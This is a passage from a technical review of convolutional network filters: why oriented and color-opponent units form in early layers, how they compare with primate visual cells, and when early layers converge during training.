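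None of this yet explains why the filters are oriented. Lufkin and colleagues' theory explains why a unit responds to one small region, but not why it prefers a vertical edge there. They state that their units do not become selective for orientation or phase, and suggest that noise in the responses may be a missing ingredient.

### Explanations from convolution and from symmetry

Two other accounts do not rely on the statistics of photographs. In *Why Convolutional Networks Learn Oriented Bandpass Filters*, Hadji and Wildes (2020) start from the fact that convolving a wave changes only its strength and phase. Waves are therefore the natural components for describing what a convolution does. A filter covers only a small region, so Hadji and Wildes multiply the wave by a window that fades toward its edges, as in a Gabor function. On this account, every convolutional layer should learn such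 filters, whatever the training images.

They fitted Gabor functions to the filters in all convolutional layers of AlexNet, ResNet-50 and VGG-16. The errors were mostly small, with a median below 0.04 in AlexNet's first layer, about what 6% random noise would cause, and below 0.02 in later layers. But many of those later filters are only 3×3 grids, and a Gabor function with adjustable frequency, orientation and width can match nine numbers fairly easily. The argument also has a gap, because waves keep their form through any convolution, including one with random weights, so this property does not show why training should prefer one filter to another.

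Marchetti, Hillar and colleagues (2023), in *Harmonics of Learning*, make the task do that work. An object keeps its category when it moves, so a good classifier's output should not change when the image shifts. Consider a filter $W$ over a ring of $d$ pixels, with complex numbers as weights, and suppose that the output depends only on the size of the weighted sum, $|W\cdot x|$. Shifting the image by one pixel has the same effect as shifting the filter the other way. If the output is to stay the same for every image, the shifted filter can differ from the original only by a factor of size 1, which we can write as $e^{i\theta}$. This means

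$$W(j+1) = e^{i\theta}\,W(j), \qquad\text{so}\qquad W(j) = W(0)\,e^{i\theta j}$$

After $d$ steps the ring closes, so $\theta$ must be a whole multiple of $2\pi/d$. The filter is therefore a wave with a whole number of cycles around the ring. Its real and imaginary parts are a cosine and a sine, the same pairing as in the energy model of complex cells. The theorem gives other patterns for other symmetries. For example, a network trained to ignore rotation learned circular ones.

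Marchetti and colleagues tested the theory by training networks to ignore an unknown set of transformations. They then used only the weights to recover the rules for combining those transformations. This worked for three sets of six or eight transformations, even though the inputs were random Gaussian numbers with no image structure. The theorem does not cover ordinary classifiers, whose weights are real numbers, and the filters it yields are waves that fill the whole input. They say the theory would need to be extended to cover localized filters such as Gabors.

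### Filters as a record of what changes the output

Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanism of feature learning in convolutional neural networks*, propose a rule that should hold in every layer, whatever the data. Write the filters of a layer as the rows of a matrix $W$, and let $x_{ij}$ be the patch of the layer's input at position $(i,j)$. After training,

$$W^\top W \;\propto\; \sum_{x}\sum_{i,j} \nabla_{x_{ij}} f(x)\;\nabla_{x_{ij}} f(x)^\top$$

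The gradient $\nabla_{x_{ij}} f(x)$ lists how much the network's output $f$ would change if each number in the patch changed slightly. The right side, the average gradient outer product, adds this up over all positions and training images. The left side is the covariance of the filters. The equation means that the layer gives the most weight to the pixel combinations that most affect the output.

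In AlexNet and one VGG network trained on ImageNet, the two sides correlated at more than 0.9 in every layer. This is less surprising than it sounds, because the filters appear on both sides of the formula. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to a patch is $W^\top$ times the gradient with respect to the layer's outputs. The correlation was lower before training, so training contributes to it. Beaglehole and colleagues proved the relationship for a single step of gradient descent starting from zero weights.

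Their better evidence comes from a method that uses no neural network. They fitted a kernel machine, which classifies an image by its similarity to the training images, and computed its average gradient outer product. They then used that matrix to reweight the pixels in each patch, and repeated the process. On photographs of house numbers, the main patterns in the matrix came to resemble edge detectors, and the same matrix picked out edges in ImageNet photographs. Accuracy rose from 81.4% to 85.0%. Edge detection can therefore emerge without backpropagation through layers. But the rule does not determine whether the individual filters are Gabors, because it fixes only $W^\top W$, which, like the energy profile, stays the same if the filters are rotated into mixtures of one another.

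### Where the predictions differ

| Explanation | Are the filters localized? | Do the labels matter? | What if the inputs are Gaussian noise? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial whitening (Chowers and Weiss) | No prediction | Only if they correlate with single components; confirmed | The profile follows the power spectrum of the noise |
| Higher-order statistics (Ingrosso and Goldt; Lufkin and colleagues) | Yes, if pixel kurtosis is negative enough; confirmed on synthetic data | Not varied independently of the images | Waves across the whole input; confirmed |
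| Structure of convolution (Hadji and Wildes) | Yes, by assumption | No | Gabor filters |
| Symmetry of the task (Marchetti and colleagues) | No | Only through the symmetry they impose | Waves; confirmed for complex weights |
| Gradient outer products (Beaglehole and colleagues) | No prediction | Yes, through the trained output | Depends on what the network learns |

Most of these accounts describe different properties of the same filters, so several can be true together. They conflict most over localization. Hadji and Wildes cite a 1986 model by Ralph Linsker that developed oriented filters from random noise, whereas Ingrosso and Goldt obtained only waves from Gaussian images. But their network could spread its weights over the whole image, while a convolutional filter has a border. They also trained a convolutional network on the images with sharp edges, using filters from 9 to 59 pixels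 wide, and the learned pattern stayed about the same. This suggests that the data, rather than the filter window, determines the pattern's width. Training a convolutional classifier with wide filters on Gaussian images would be a more direct test. If the data determines the width, the filters should learn waves that extend to the border, whereas if the window does, they should learn Gabor functions.

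### When oriented filters do not appear

Yosinski's team wrote that Gabor-like filters and color blobs are so common that anything else makes researchers suspect bad settings or a software bug. Filters can also look different for a more ordinary reason, such as their small size. A 3×3 filter can hold a full cycle of only the finest stripes. In Hadji and Wildes's fits, the first-layer errors were smallest for AlexNet (11×11 filters), larger for ResNet-50 (7×7), and largest for VGG-16 (3×3).

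Whether training on small photographs produces oriented filters is less certain. *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (2026) found that the filters in CIFAR-10 networks were color patches, barely more Gabor-like than random filters. Yet Beaglehole's kernel machines learned oriented patterns from the same set of images. The two results are compatible because the kernel result concerns the main patterns in a matrix, and individual filters can be mixtures of those patterns with no recognizable structure.

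The design of the first few layers also changes what the filters look like. The network in *Emergence of Lie symmetries in functional architectures learned by CNNs* has an extra filtering step before the usual first layer. That first layer contained sharply oriented filters and no round blobs, whereas it contained both without the extra step.

Hadji and Wildes found a few filters that were flat or had no visible structure, and judged that learning had failed there. A weak error signal could be the cause, since a filter that receives little correction stays close to its random initial values. Another possible cause is the problem Zeiler and Fergus corrected, in which a few filters dominate the others. Neither study varied the strength of the error signal, so the evidence does not distinguish between these causes.

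### Training with a teacher that receives only changes in brightness

The training signal can alter the filters even when the photographs stay the same. Kihara, Yasuki and Taki showed this in *The Shape of Events* (September 2026) with event cameras, whose pixels report only changes in brightness. An edge produces a signal whenever it moves across the sensor, while a uniform surface produces none. The existing N-ImageNet dataset contains event-camera recordings of ImageNet photographs shown on a monitor, so each photograph has a matching event version.

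They used distillation, in which a student network learns to match the category probabilities that a teacher network assigns. The teacher received the event recordings and the student received the ordinary color photographs. The student minimized

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CE}} + \alpha T^2\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{KL}}$$

The first term measures errors on the true labels, and the second measures disagreement with the teacher. The temperature $T$, set to 3, softens the probabilities so that unlikely categories count for more. One student learned from the teacher alone ($\alpha = 1$) and another from both the teacher and the true labels ($\alpha = 0.2$). All the main networks were ResNet-34s.

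The baseline network, trained on labels only, had many noisy, fine-grained first-layer filters. The student that learned from the teacher alone had smoother ones, which Kihara and colleagues sort into single-color filters, color-opponent filters and oriented, Gabor-like filters. Neighboring weights in the student's filters were much more strongly correlated than in the baseline's, and so were the weights for red, green and blue. Despite its smoother filters, the student was less accurate than the baseline (53.5% against 73.9%), largely because the teacher reached only 48.4% on the event recordings.

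Both networks trained on the same photographs, so the content of the images cannot explain the difference. The random alterations applied during training differed, but Kihara and colleagues argue that they are not the cause. The result shows that supervision can shape the first layer, an effect the whitening formula leaves out. The result does not refute the formula, because a smaller effective number of training steps would also shift a layer toward coarser patterns.

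The student that learned from both sources kept an accuracy of 69.7%. On images that combine the outline of one object with the texture of another, it scored 0.375 for choosing by shape, against the baseline's 0.212. It also lost less accuracy than the baseline when the photographs were turned gray. A student whose teacher had trained on computed edge maps scored only 0.270 for shape, so learning from outlines does not fully reproduce the effect. The correlations within the first-layer filters of the student with both sources stayed close to the baseline's. A network can therefore rely more on shape without much smoother filters in its first layer, and at least part of the change must lie in later layers.

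## Color-contrast and color-opponent units, from 2012

Many of the color filters in a classifier's first layer are color-contrast units. One color excites such a unit, and a roughly complementary color beside it inhibits the unit. Vision scientists had found cells with similar properties in animals decades earlier, and researchers who measure color in networks use their vocabulary.

### Opponent signals in the eye and brain

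The human retina has three types of cone cell, most sensitive to long (L), medium (M) and short (S) wavelengths of light. Cells further along the visual pathway combine the cones' signals in three ways. The first compares L with M, which vision scientists loosely call red-green. The second compares S with L and M together, which they loosely call blue-yellow. The third adds the signals and carries brightness. A cell is color-opponent if some colors raise its activity above its resting level and others lower it below that level.

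*How Convolutional Neural Network Architecture Biases Learned Opponency and Colour Tuning* (Harris, Mihai and Hare, 2020) recounts how the interpretation of color-opponent cells changed. In 1966 Russell De Valois and colleagues sorted such cells in the monkey's lateral geniculate nucleus into red-green and blue-yellow types. This seemed to confirm Ewald Hering's 19th-century theory that red, green, blue and yellow are "unique hues", because none of them looks like a mixture of other colors. But measurements in 1984 showed that the cells' axes follow the cone signals and do not line up with Hering's hues.

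A single-opponent cell responds to a color that fills its receptive field. A double-opponent cell responds strongly to a color pattern, such as a border, but weakly or not at all to a uniform color. *Coding of chromatic spatial contrast by macaque V1 neurons* illustrates double opponency with a cell excited by red light on one side of its receptive field and by green light on the other.

Both types are easy to build as convolutional filters. For example, a single-opponent 3×3 filter can have a weight of 1 everywhere in its red grid and −1 everywhere in its green grid. A double-opponent filter can have −1, 0, 1 in every row of its red grid and 1, 0, −1 in every row of its green grid. Both filters have blue weights of zero and no bias.

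| Image patch | Red values in each row | Green values in each row | Single-opponent sum | Double-opponent sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform gray | 5, 5, 5 | 5, 5, 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Uniform red | 8, 8, 8 | 2, 2, 2 | 54 | 0 |
| Dark left, bright right | 2, 5, 8 | 2, 5, 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Green left, red right | 2, 5, 8 | 8, 5, 2 | 0 | 36 |
| Red left, green right | 8, 5, 2 | 2, 5, 8 | 0 | −36 |

A change in brightness raises or lowers red and green together, so the opposite signs cancel it. The double-opponent filter also cancels any uniform color, because the weights within each grid add to zero. If its two grids had the same signs, it would detect brightness edges instead. Learned filters are rarely balanced this exactly, so most color filters also respond somewhat to brightness.

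### AlexNet's two halves

AlexNet has two halves because Krizhevsky's team divided the network between two graphics processors. The halves exchange no signals in the first two layers. *Branch Specialization* (Voss and colleagues, 2021) reports that one half learned black-and-white Gabor filters and the other learned low-frequency color detectors, although nothing in the design assigned color to either.

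For *Processing of chromatic information in a deep convolutional neural network* (2018), Alban Flachot and Karl Gegenfurtner trained 34 more copies of AlexNet to see how reliably this happens. Flachot (2022), in *On the Color Vision of Deep Neural Networks*, reports that 32 of the 35 networks, including the original, separated color from brightness more than expected by chance, many of them almost perfectly. Copies that separated the two more cleanly tended to be more accurate (a correlation of 0.41), but accuracy varied by less than half a percent, so any benefit is small.

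Voss and colleagues suspect a positive feedback loop. If one half starts with slightly more color units, the next layer in that half has more color information to build on. The error signal from those later units then strengthens the color units that feed them. This would explain why isolated halves become different, but not why they divide by color rather than, say, orientation. A likely reason is that first-layer filters already come in two kinds. Flachot found that the first-layer filters of two VGG networks, which have no halves, were also mostly either sensitive to color or insensitive to it. The feedback would then only have to sort the two kinds into separate halves.

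The separation can continue past the second layer. In a more recent experiment with parallel streams through all the convolutional layers, color separated from shape in most of the trained networks. Deleting the color stream reduced accuracy on inanimate objects.

Voss's team found a comparable concentration in InceptionV1, where 30 curve-related units of mixed3b are all in the 5×5 branch. That case is weaker evidence for a feedback loop than AlexNet, whose halves are identical in design, because InceptionV1's branches have different filter sizes and a curve may need a larger filter.

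### How many units depend on color?

Ivet Rafegas and Maria Vanrell developed a color selectivity index for individual units. They collected the image patches that excite a unit most and measured how much its response changes when the same patches are shown in gray. The index is low for a unit that responds equally to both versions and high for one that depends on color. They also averaged each unit's patches into a single picture and read the unit's preferred hue from it.

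Rafegas and Vanrell found in *Color spaces emerging from deep convolutional networks* (2016) that color selectivity fell from early to deeper layers. A year later, in *Color Representation in CNNs*, they distinguished three levels of color representation. The earliest units measured color along a few opponent axes. Beyond the first layer, units for single hues covered the whole color circle, and in deeper layers color became entangled with the shapes of objects and their parts. According to Flachot, their later study of the VGG-M network classed an average of 32% of units as color-sensitive.

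Engilberge, Collins and Süsstrunk (2017), in *Color Representation in Deep Neural Networks*, obtained a much lower figure. They studied VGG-19 and AlexNet with about 3,000 photographs from one dataset and 15,000 from ImageNet. For each unit $j$ they computed

$$C_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} a_j^{(i)} - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} a_j^{(i')}$$

where $a_j^{(i)}$ is the unit's average activity for color image $i$, and $i'$ is the gray version of the same image. They called a unit color-sensitive if $|C_j|$ exceeded twice the standard deviation of $C$ in its layer. In VGG-19, 7.1% of units passed, with little variation between layers.

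The threshold accounts for much of that result. In any bell-shaped distribution centered on zero, about 5% of values lie more than two standard deviations from zero, so a layer in which every unit used color heavily could produce nearly the same percentage. The measure can be used to find the most color-sensitive units in a layer, but not to count how many units use color. Flachot adds that the test photographs showed categories such as planes and sheep, which have no typical color to help identify them.

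Engilberge and colleagues then showed the selected units 100 images, each filled with a single hue. Most units had one or two preferred hues, while a few responded to almost every hue except one. Some did not respond at all, possibly because a balanced double-opponent filter gives zero for any uniform color, as in the worked example.

### Hue and chroma through the layers

Flachot and Gegenfurtner's 2018 experiments used colored disks on a gray background, which do contain color borders. The response to colored disks relative to gray ones rose sharply in AlexNet's last convolutional layer. This rise is compatible with the decline that the other two teams found, because deep units respond weakly to plain disks of any kind. Their absolute response to color can therefore fall while its ratio to their response to gray rises.

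Flachot and Gegenfurtner (2021), in *Color for object recognition*, therefore tailored stimuli to each unit in AlexNet, VGG-16 and VGG-19. For each unit, they searched 1.2 million training images for the patch that excited it most and divided that patch into segments by color. They then recolored one segment at a time, keeping the pattern of light and dark intact. The rise in the last convolutional layers appeared again in all three networks.

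The type of opponency depended on the size of a unit's receptive field. In the first layer of the VGG networks, which has 3×3 filters, most color-sensitive units were single-opponent. In the fourth layer, most were double-opponent, as they were in AlexNet's first layer. Flachot puts the transition at a width of about 10 pixels. A very small filter has little room for two colors side by side, so the absence of double-opponent units from a network's first layer may reflect the filter size more than what the network needs.

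The experiments also separated hue from chroma, the strength of a color. A segment in the wrong hue usually excited a unit less than the same segment in gray. Recognition accuracy was also lower for images with hues rotated by about 90 degrees than for gray versions. Accuracy was lowest near this rotation rather than at 180 degrees, the opposite color. Some units had a second preferred hue in the same segment, usually opposite the first, so a rotation of 180 degrees would excite them again.

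### A narrow layer makes units opponent

Rafegas and Vanrell called a unit double-opponent if two roughly opposite hues excited it. Harris and colleagues objected that such a unit may respond to both colors without distinguishing them. The physiological definition also requires that some colors lower the unit's activity below a baseline. Harris and colleagues used the response to a black image as that baseline. They called a unit color-opponent if its responses to 360 fully saturated hues fell on both sides of the baseline, spatially opponent if its responses to gray striped gratings did, and double-opponent if it met both criteria.

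Harris's team used a 2019 network design by Jack Lindsey and colleagues that imitates the narrow connection between eye and brain. Two "retinal" convolutional layers feed into up to four "ventral" ones. The second retinal layer is the bottleneck and has between 1 and 32 units. The team trained ten networks on CIFAR-10 for each combination of bottleneck width and ventral depth, and 2,490 networks across all their experiments.

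As the bottleneck narrowed, the share of its units that were color-opponent rose, approaching 100% at a width of one, while the share in the next layer fell. With a wide bottleneck, the layers were much more alike. Most color-opponent units were also spatially opponent. Harris and colleagues suggest that a narrow layer needs a more efficient color code. Opponency can provide one because a unit with a positive baseline can signal one color by increasing its output and the opposite color by decreasing it. If units could only increase their output, signaling both colors this way would take two of them.

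Width also affected which colors the units preferred. In narrow layers, most opponent units were simply excited by some of the red, green and blue channels and inhibited by others. Shallow networks with wide bottlenecks contained more units with complicated, nonlinear tuning, for example to orange-red or cyan-blue. Units excited most by blue and inhibited by yellow, red or green were most common in deep networks with narrow bottlenecks.

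Flachot criticizes the test for using only gray gratings, so no stimulus contained a border between colors. The double-opponent filter in the worked example would fail both parts of the test, because it gives zero for gray edges and for uniform colors. Harris and colleagues set no minimum response, so a learned filter with a slight imbalance would still pass. Their percentages therefore measure how common opponency is, but not how strong.

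The effect of bottleneck width was also weaker outside CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, opponency rose only in the narrowest bottlenecks and fell quickly as they widened. Those networks reached only 5% to 20% accuracy, so they are poor evidence about successful classifiers. Networks that sorted larger photographs into six types of scene reached up to 80% accuracy and had many more opponent units, but the difference between layers appeared only with a bottleneck of one unit.

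### Color in InceptionV1

InceptionV1 has no such bottleneck in its early layers, and color units appear in all five. In conv2d0, most units are either Gabor filters or color-contrast units, though both kinds are messier than in later networks. The next layer, conv2d1, combines their outputs at single positions and produces color-contrast units that tolerate more variation in the pattern.

Color center-surround units appear in conv2d2. They compare the color at the center of the receptive field with the color around it, so they detect a colored spot instead of a border in one direction. *Computational modeling of spatiotemporal afterimage visual perception with spiking neural networks* gives a simple version of the calculation. It computes a blue-yellow signal, $B/3 - (R+G)/6$, at each pixel, then multiplies the signal at the center by −4 and at the four nearest neighbors by 1, and adds the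 results. If the signal is −3 at a yellow center and 3 at its blue neighbors, the sum is 12 + 12 = 24. Any uniform color gives zero. InceptionV1 also has center-surround units in mixed3a and mixed3b, where they can cover larger spots.

Up to conv2d2, color-contrast units mostly compare nearly complementary colors, such as blue and yellow. In mixed3a, many color units instead compare a color with the absence of color, and "black and white" units respond when color is missing. A single filter on pixels cannot respond most strongly to gray, because if red raises its weighted sum above the value for gray of the same brightness, the complementary color lowers it. A later unit can detect gray by having negative weights from units for many colors. Some ImageNet categories may contain more black-and-white photographs than others, which would make such a unit useful for classification.

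By mixed3b, boundary detectors also use color contrast as one of several signs of an object's boundary. Their response depends little on which color is on which side.

### How similar are they to primate color cells?

The closest parallel with primate vision is the order in which single and double opponency appear. Primates have single-opponent cells in the lateral geniculate nucleus and many double-opponent cells in the primary visual cortex (V1), and the VGG networks also progress from single- to double-opponent units. But AlexNet has double-opponent units in its first layer, so this order is not a general property of classifiers.

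In macaques, the range of preferred hues widens from one visual stage to the next. Geniculate cells cluster around two color axes, V1 cells prefer a wider range of hues, and cells in the next area, V2, have no preferred axis. The range narrowed instead in all three networks that Flachot and Gegenfurtner studied, where early units covered a wide range of hues and later ones favored a blue-orange axis. The macaque pattern may be less clear-cut, because *Neural mechanisms of color encoding in macaque V1* reports that preferred hues recorded at the center of gaze were also strongly biased toward blue-orange.

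Estimates of the proportion of color cells vary too widely to be useful for comparison. That study found color tuning in 110 of 595 neurons (18%), while the review *The mechanism of human color vision and potential implanted devices* cites a figure of up to 64% for two layers of V1. Estimates for networks vary just as widely depending on the test.

### Image statistics, RGB encoding or the task?

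Natural colors alone can produce opponent axes. Belsten, Frady and Olshausen (2026), in *Emergence of unique hues from sparse coding of color in natural scenes*, simulated cone responses to more than 225 million pixels from 503 photographs, ignoring the pixels' positions. The principal components of these responses were brightness, S against L and M, and L against M, which match the axes of geniculate cells. Brightness varied more than ten times as much as either color component.

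They then rescaled the components to equal variance and applied sparse coding, allowing only positive activities. With six patterns, the method found black, white and Hering's four hues (red, green, blue and yellow). As with oriented filters, covariances and sparse coding gave different results from the same images. The result depends on the number of patterns, which the researchers chose. With five, the model had no separate green, and yellow shifted toward yellow-green.

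Classifiers receive red, green and blue values rather than cone signals, which also affects their color axes. Flachot and Gegenfurtner found that AlexNet's first-layer color filters clustered around two principal components of the training images' RGB colors, though the clusters were broad and visible only when they pooled all 35 networks. One component runs from orange to blue, roughly (1, 0, −1) in red, green and blue. Principal components are at right angles to each other, so if brightness is roughly (1, 1, 1), the third component must be close to (1, −2, 1), which contrasts magenta with green.

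Magenta against green was also the main axis in Harris's networks. But magenta and green are extreme points of the RGB encoding, with every channel at either its maximum or zero. Even in untrained networks, these extremes were the hues that excited units most. Image statistics and the encoding therefore predict the same axis.

To separate the effects of the training images and the RGB encoding, Harris and colleagues rotated every hue in the images by 90 degrees. The most common preferred hues moved to the RGB extremes nearest their rotated positions. A smaller group of units switched their preference from orange-red to green, a shift of exactly 90 degrees. The images thus roughly determine which hues units prefer, while the encoding shifts most units' preferences toward the RGB extremes.

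They also trained networks on images in CIELAB, an encoding with one channel for lightness and two for opponent colors. About as many units were opponent as before. *Spatial and Colour Opponency in Anatomically Constrained Deep Networks* (2019), an earlier paper on the same networks, interpreted this as evidence that opponency comes from natural image statistics. The result shows that opponency does not depend on RGB, but the networks and their task were unchanged, so it cannot separate the effect of image statistics from the effects of the networks and task.

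The best evidence that color opponency depends on the classification task comes from networks trained on images with randomly shuffled color channels, so that a red object might appear green or blue. Most color opponency disappeared, while spatial opponency remained. Shuffling leaves the sum of the three channels and the sum of their squares unchanged at every pixel, so the images vary in color as much as before, and principal component analysis would still separate color from brightness. But shuffling removes any reliable link between a color and a category, which suggests that classifiers form color-opponent units largely because color helps them predict the label.

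## When early filters form during training, from 2013

Training a classifier on ImageNet takes hundreds of thousands of weight updates, and researchers often say that the early layers form near the beginning. They may mean that an early layer stops changing, that its filters start to look like edge or color detectors, or that later layers come to depend on it. These don't always happen together. When Chowers and Weiss froze a first layer at its random starting values, its filters never came to look like such detectors, but the later layers still learned to use its outputs.

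### When a layer stops changing

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, trained an eight-layer network on ImageNet for 70 epochs, or passes through the training set, and examined a random selection of its units at eight points between epochs 1 and 64. For each unit, they found the training image that activated it most and traced the activity back to the pixels responsible. To do this, they set all other activity in the layer to zero and ran the network in reverse. The reverse pass puts each pooled value back where the maximum had been, applies the ReLU, and passes the result through flipped copies of the filters. The resulting pictures settled within a few epochs in the lower layers but took shape only after 40 to 50 epochs in the upper layers.

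Zeiler and Fergus judged this by eye. A unit's picture can also change suddenly because a different training image now excites the unit most, even if the unit itself has barely changed. Their first snapshot comes after one epoch, or about 10,000 updates (1.3 million images in batches of 128), so the snapshots cannot show when a filter formed within that epoch. *Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?* (2017) reports the same order in AlexNet, where the responses of early-layer units converged quickly in the first two epochs and later changes were increasingly limited to the last layers.

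Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017), in *SVCCA*, replaced visual judgment with a number that compares a layer partway through training with the same layer at the end. SVCCA stands for singular vector canonical correlation analysis. It starts by running the same images through both versions of the layer. Each unit's outputs, over all images and positions, form one long list of numbers. Singular value decomposition then finds the mixtures of units whose outputs vary most, and the method keeps enough of them to account for 99% of the variance, because many of the others are mostly noise. Next, canonical correlation analysis looks for one mixture from each version such that the two correlate as strongly as possible. It then finds a second pair, uncorrelated with the first, and so on. The similarity is the average correlation,

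$$\bar\rho = \frac{1}{\min(m_1, m_2)}\sum_i \rho_i$$

where $\rho_i$ is the correlation of pair $i$, and $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the numbers of mixtures kept from the two versions.

SVCCA ignores how a layer divides its information among units. For example, if two units have uncorrelated outputs $a$ and $b$ with equal variance, and by the end of training they output $a+b$ and $a-b$, each unit's correlation with its later self is only 0.71 in absolute value. The similarity is still 1, because linear combinations of the early outputs match the final outputs exactly. SVCCA can therefore show that a layer carries the same information as it will at the end of training, but not that its individual units have taken their final form, which is what matters for neuron families.

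Raghu and colleagues applied the method to a plain convolutional network and a ResNet, both trained on CIFAR-10. Layers closer to the input generally reached their final state sooner, except for the very top layers.

The first layer may score high on this measure even before training. Sixty-four random 3×3 filters already preserve nearly all the information in a color patch, and before the ReLU, trained filters only mix the same inputs differently, so canonical correlation analysis alone would give a similarity close to 1. The ReLU and the 99% cutoff weaken this effect in real comparisons, but it could still be part of the reason the first layer appears to learn quickly.

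Chen, Yuille and Zhou (2023), in *Which Layer Is Learning Faster?*, also found that shallower layers tend to converge faster, and called this layer convergence bias. They found that the shallower layers have flatter minima, meaning that small changes to their final weights affect the error less. This, they argue, makes the gradients in those layers more stable from one update to the next, which allows faster training. Deeper layers may also converge later because a layer cannot settle while its inputs are still changing.

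They also found that shallower layers tend to learn the low-frequency components of the target function. "Frequency" here means how rapidly the desired output varies as the input changes, not the spatial frequency of a pattern in the image, so the result does not mean that early filters should detect coarse patterns.

### Freezing layers early

If lower layers finish training first, there is little reason to keep updating them. Raghu's team tested this with a schedule they called Freeze Training. In a network with ten layers, the schedule stops updating the first layer after a tenth of the training time, the second after two tenths, and so on. For ResNets, they similarly froze whole blocks of layers. This avoids computing gradients for the frozen layers. Averaged over ten runs on CIFAR-10, the schedule also appeared to improve accuracy on new images.

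The result fits bottom-up convergence but is weak evidence for it, because on CIFAR-10 the later layers can compensate for early layers that have learned nothing, as they did for Chowers and Weiss's random first layer. Zhang, Bengio and Singer went further with ResNets in *Are All Layers Created Equal?* (2019). Each stage of a ResNet has several blocks, and a skip connection carries each block's input past the block and adds it to the output. They left every block except the first in each stage at its random starting values and trained the rest.

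| Network and dataset | Error after normal training | Error with those blocks frozen at random values | Error with those blocks removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152, CIFAR-10 | 8.54% | 9.17% | 9.23% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 34.74% | 44.36% | 41.50% |

On CIFAR-10, the network performed almost as well without these blocks. The drop in performance was much larger on ImageNet, which would therefore be a more demanding test of Freeze Training. Yosinski's transfer experiments come closer to such a test because they froze first layers that had finished training on other ImageNet categories, with almost no loss in performance.

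### The first few hundred updates

Frankle, Schwab and Morcos (2020) studied the start of training in much finer detail in *The Early Phase of Neural Network Training*. Their main example was ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, where an epoch is about 400 updates. An ImageNet epoch has roughly 25 times as many, so epoch counts from the two datasets are not comparable.

In the first ten updates, the gradients were very large and many weights changed sign. The gradients then shrank, reached a minimum after about 200 updates, and rose to a stable level by update 500. Accuracy reached 55% at the end of the first epoch, approached 80% by update 2,000, and finished at 91.5%.

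To find out whether these early changes mattered, Frankle and colleagues trained the network to the end and deleted the smallest 20% of its weights. They reset the surviving weights to their values at some early update, trained the smaller network, and repeated the process. When they reset the weights to update 500 or later, a network with 16.8% of the weights matched the original's accuracy. Resetting them to their initial random values gave worse results. Training lasts about 64,000 updates, so the network acquires something important in the first 1%.

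What the network gains early in training depends on how its weights are arranged, not just on their overall distribution. Shuffling the weights within each layer at update 500 removed the whole benefit. Shuffling them within each filter did slightly less damage, but it also changed the weights less.

The network can reach a similar state without category labels, though far more slowly. Forty epochs of training to recognize how far an image had been rotated gave about the same benefit as 1.25 epochs of ordinary training. Random labels gave no benefit, and training on them for more than ten epochs was harmful. These experiments treat the network as a whole, so they cannot show whether the first layer changed before the others.

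### When filters become recognizable

For their study of kurtosis, Ricci and colleagues saved the first-layer filters of three ImageNet networks at 50 logarithmically spaced points in training, so there are as many snapshots between updates 100 and 1,000 as between 1,000 and 10,000. This let them time the appearance of Gabor-like filters more finely than Zeiler and Fergus could, even within the first epoch. CNN Filter DB also reports filter statistics measured over the course of training.

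Recognizable structure can take thousands of updates to form. *Persistent Entropy as a Detector of Phase Transitions* (2026) treats each filter as a point in space and tests whether the points form a ring. Edge filters should form one, because rotating an edge through a full turn returns it to its starting orientation. In networks trained on CIFAR-10, the first-layer filters settled into a stable ring only around update 10,000, about when accuracy levelled off.

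This is later than we would expect from the bottom-up order, but it does not contradict the SVCCA result. A layer can carry its final information early while individual filters continue to change, as in the example with $a+b$ and $a-b$. A ring is also imperfect evidence of learning, because in networks trained on handwritten digits, the second layer already contained one at the start of training.

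Some filters still don't resemble edge detectors after training. *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* measures Gabor-like structure by dividing the peak of a filter's frequency spectrum by the spectrum's mean. First-layer filters averaged 1.73 before training and 1.99 after ordinary training on CIFAR-10, with standard deviations of about 0.5.

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tracked curve detectors, or any other InceptionV1 family, while a convolutional network trained. The closest recent work is on vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and exchange information among them. *IRIS* (2026) used striped gratings to measure the orientation selectivity of individual units at successive training checkpoints of one such model, OpenCLIP ViT-H/14. The early and middle layers gained orientation-selective units during training,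 while the deep layers lost selectivity. This pattern matured earliest in the shallowest layers. Some units in the early and middle layers were selective even before training, so a count of selective units means little without an untrained network for comparison. The same procedure would work for curve detectors, with drawn curves in place of gratings.

*Sparse CLIP* (2026) examined the features of another image-and-text model at 1%, 3%, 10%, 30% and 100% of training and found that some changed their meaning completely. These features represent whole concepts rather than edges, but the same could happen to an early-layer unit. A researcher who traces a finished curve detector back through training might find that it once detected something else.

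### When later layers depend on the early ones

Zhang and colleagues measured this dependence directly by resetting one layer of a fully trained network to its weights from before training, then testing the network without retraining it. They called a layer critical if resetting it ruined the predictions and ambient if resetting it made almost no difference.

In a network of fully connected layers trained on handwritten digits, only the first layer was critical. Returning the other layers to their original random weights caused little loss of accuracy, but giving any layer new random weights reduced accuracy to chance. In VGG networks on CIFAR-10, more layers were critical, again those near the input. In ResNets, critical layers were spread through the network, and more blocks became critical on the harder ImageNet task.

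How far a layer's weights moved during training did not clearly predict whether the layer was critical. Resetting one layer at a time also did not show how much of the network was dispensable, because layers that still worked after being reset individually often failed when Zhang's team reset them together.

The finding that VGG networks depend heavily on their first layers is compatible with the flat minima that Chen and colleagues found in shallow layers, because flatness describes the effect of small changes near the final weights and a reset is a large change. It is also compatible with the finding that a frozen random first layer is harmless. The rest of the network can adapt to a frozen layer during training, but a reset after training removes weights that the network has already adapted to.

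In ResNet-50 networks trained with batch normalization and weight decay, resetting many layers to their random initial weights hurt performance less than resetting them to their weights after the first epoch. Zhang and colleagues suggest that aggressive early learning makes large changes, which later training rebalances.

### Blurred images and critical periods

A kitten that cannot see through one eye during a certain period after birth may never gain normal vision in that eye. In *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017) looked for a similar effect in a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. They shrank the images from 32×32 pixels to 8×8 and enlarged them again, which removed fine detail much as a cataract does. After a chosen number of epochs, they switched to sharp images and trained for another 160 epochs.

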